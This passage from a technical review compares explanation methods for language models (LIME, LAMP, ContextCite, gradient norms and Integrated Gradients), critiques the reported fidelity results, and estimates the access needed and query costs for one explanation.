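Narrowing the input clearly helps, but the proxy does not improve quality. The paper describes the version without a proxy inconsistently, but that version must have narrowed the input with the target model itself, because LIME on the whole document scores zero. The proxy is useful because it reduces the number of queries to an expensive model.

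The exact zeros are odd, because even a poor list of 100 words should occasionally include a word from the relevant clause. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the number of words, since 1,000 samples are too few to estimate 6,000 weights. But ContextCite also has fewer samples than weights, and it still works because it uses a lasso, which picks out a few large weights. If Liu and colleagues used ridge regression, LIME's default, a lasso might have improved the result somewhat without any narrowing.

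They also report that narrowing improved explanations of film reviews by 11.4% on average. This figure is biased upwards because they narrowed the set of removable words step by step, measured the fidelity at each step, and reported the highest. The unnarrowed setting was the starting point, so the reported fidelity could hardly have been lower than without narrowing.

A proxy can also discard a passage that the target model relies on, and the later stage cannot recover it. Two queries to the target would expose most such errors. The first deletes all the surviving passages, which should change the answer. The second keeps only those passages, which should preserve the answer.

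### A surrogate built on the model's own reasons

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) fit a surrogate to a model's stated reasons instead of to words. They ask the model to classify a text, state a probability, and list the factors behind its decision with an importance weight for each. Ten repetitions give about 50 factors, which the model condenses to five. They then change the five weights slightly at random, send them back with the text, and ask for a new probability. After 50 rounds, they fit a weighted sum of the importance weights to the stated probabilities.

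The coefficients show how the stated probability responds when someone tells the model that, say, the acting matters more than the plot, but not whether the model relied on the acting when it first classified the review. Chen and colleagues accordingly present LAMP as a check on whether a model behaves consistently with its stated reasons.

They compared its R² with LIME's on film reviews (IMDB), prompts that only look harmful (PH) and hateful texts (HateBS). Each cell gives LAMP first and LIME second:

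| Model | IMDB | PH | HateBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.21 |

LIME has the higher value in seven of the twelve cells and LAMP in three, but neither fits well. Fitting five factors to 50 samples would give an average R² of about 0.10 even if the probabilities were pure noise, so an R² of 0.16 is little evidence of a real fit.

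The values also measure different things, since LAMP varies importance weights while LIME deletes words. Both methods explain a probability that the model writes as text, such as "0.85", rather than the probability it assigns to an answer. If a model writes 0.95 for nearly every variant of a text, a surrogate has almost no variation to fit, and any rounding adds noise. The table therefore can't show which method better describes the classification itself.

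On rewritten texts, LAMP predicted the model's stated probability far better than LIME did. LAMP's mean squared errors ranged from 0.004 to 0.076, and LIME's from 0.129 to 0.721. Always guessing 0.5 would have been more accurate than LIME in eight of the twelve cases, which suggests that something was wrong with the fit. Chen and colleagues estimated LIME's word weights from 50 samples without a regularization penalty, and a film review usually has more than 50 words. LAMP also used more information, because the model supplied new importance weights along with its new probability for each rewritten text, and LAMP used those weights in its prediction. LIME used only the words, some of which were not in the original text.

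### Gradients on generative models

The gradient norm had the best record on BERT, but ContextCite beat it on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find, in agreement with the BERT results, that norms worked better than the gradient multiplied by the input, which keeps the sign. They did not compare ContextCite with Integrated Gradients. Hidden instructions would test gradient methods and surrogates more fairly than deleting sentences does, much as planted tokens did for BERT.

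Chen and colleagues did include Integrated Gradients, on two open-weight models and the hateful texts:

| Model | R²: LAMP | R²: Integrated Gradients | Error on rewritten texts: LAMP | Error on rewritten texts: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.106 | 0.022 |

LAMP has the higher R², but Integrated Gradients has about a fifth of LAMP's error on new text. The difference in error is not statistically significant (p = 0.23 and 0.13). The R² values are also hardly comparable, because they measure how well different surrogates fit different outputs. Integrated Gradients is not a surrogate, so Chen and colleagues had to build one from it. They added noise to the embeddings of the most influential tokens, recomputed the Integrated Gradients scores each time, and regressed the class probability on them. That probability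 came from the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, while LAMP's came from what the model wrote.

These experiments give some reason to prefer a sentence-level surrogate for long contexts, but very little evidence on whether LIME or gradients identify the right words in a prompt.

### Who can use which method

As of December 2026, the developers of the strongest models do not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot compute gradients for them. Anyone with suitable hardware can compute gradients for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but an explanation of an open model cannot be assumed to hold for a closed one, because the two may rely on different parts of the input.

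Fitting a surrogate to log probabilities requires less access, but still more than many interfaces offer. The user needs the probability of every token in a particular answer, even tokens the model would no longer generate once part of the input is removed. An interface can't provide this for a long answer if it reports probabilities only for the tokens the model generated, or for a few likely alternatives. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to the scores of the entire vocabulary whenever they use log probabilities.

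One-word answers are easier to explain. In early 2025, Kang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to answer only "True" or "False" and used the difference between the log probabilities of the two words. Providers can change what an interface returns from one model to the next, so it helps to check before planning an explanation that depends on it.

With a text-only interface, a user can fall back on similarity scores. The user can also ask each perturbed question several times and record how often the model outputs "True". With 20 repetitions, the standard error of that share is up to 0.11, and the method needs 20 times as many queries.

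### What one explanation costs

Consider a prompt of 2,000 tokens, made up of 100 sentences, and an answer of 200 tokens. If a placeholder stands in for each removed token, every query is as long as the original:

| Method | Queries | Prompt tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, smallest setting | 32 | 64,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 200,000 |
| C-LIME, ten samples per sentence | 1,000 | 2 million |
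| ProxySPEX | 1,300–5,300 | 2.7–10.6 million |
| LIME, library default | 5,000 | 10 million |
| SPEX, largest setting | 31,488 | 63 million |

Computing the gradient norm takes one forward and backward pass, which is roughly as much computation as three queries. Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 such passes.

At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, 32 samples cost about $0.19 and 5,000 cost $30. Deleting sentences instead of masking them halves both costs, because half the prompt is missing on average. Scoring the original answer adds 6,400 tokens for 32 samples and a million for 5,000. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the computation for ContextCite at 32 times that of generating the answer, which is an upper limit because shortened contexts take less computation.

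Waiting time is less of an obstacle than cost, since the queries are independent and can run in parallel. Chen and colleagues report that 50 queries took 1.2 seconds on average.

Text-only access is more expensive because the model has to generate a new answer for every sample, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. At $15 per million output tokens, the new answers would add about $0.10 for 32 samples and $15 for 5,000.
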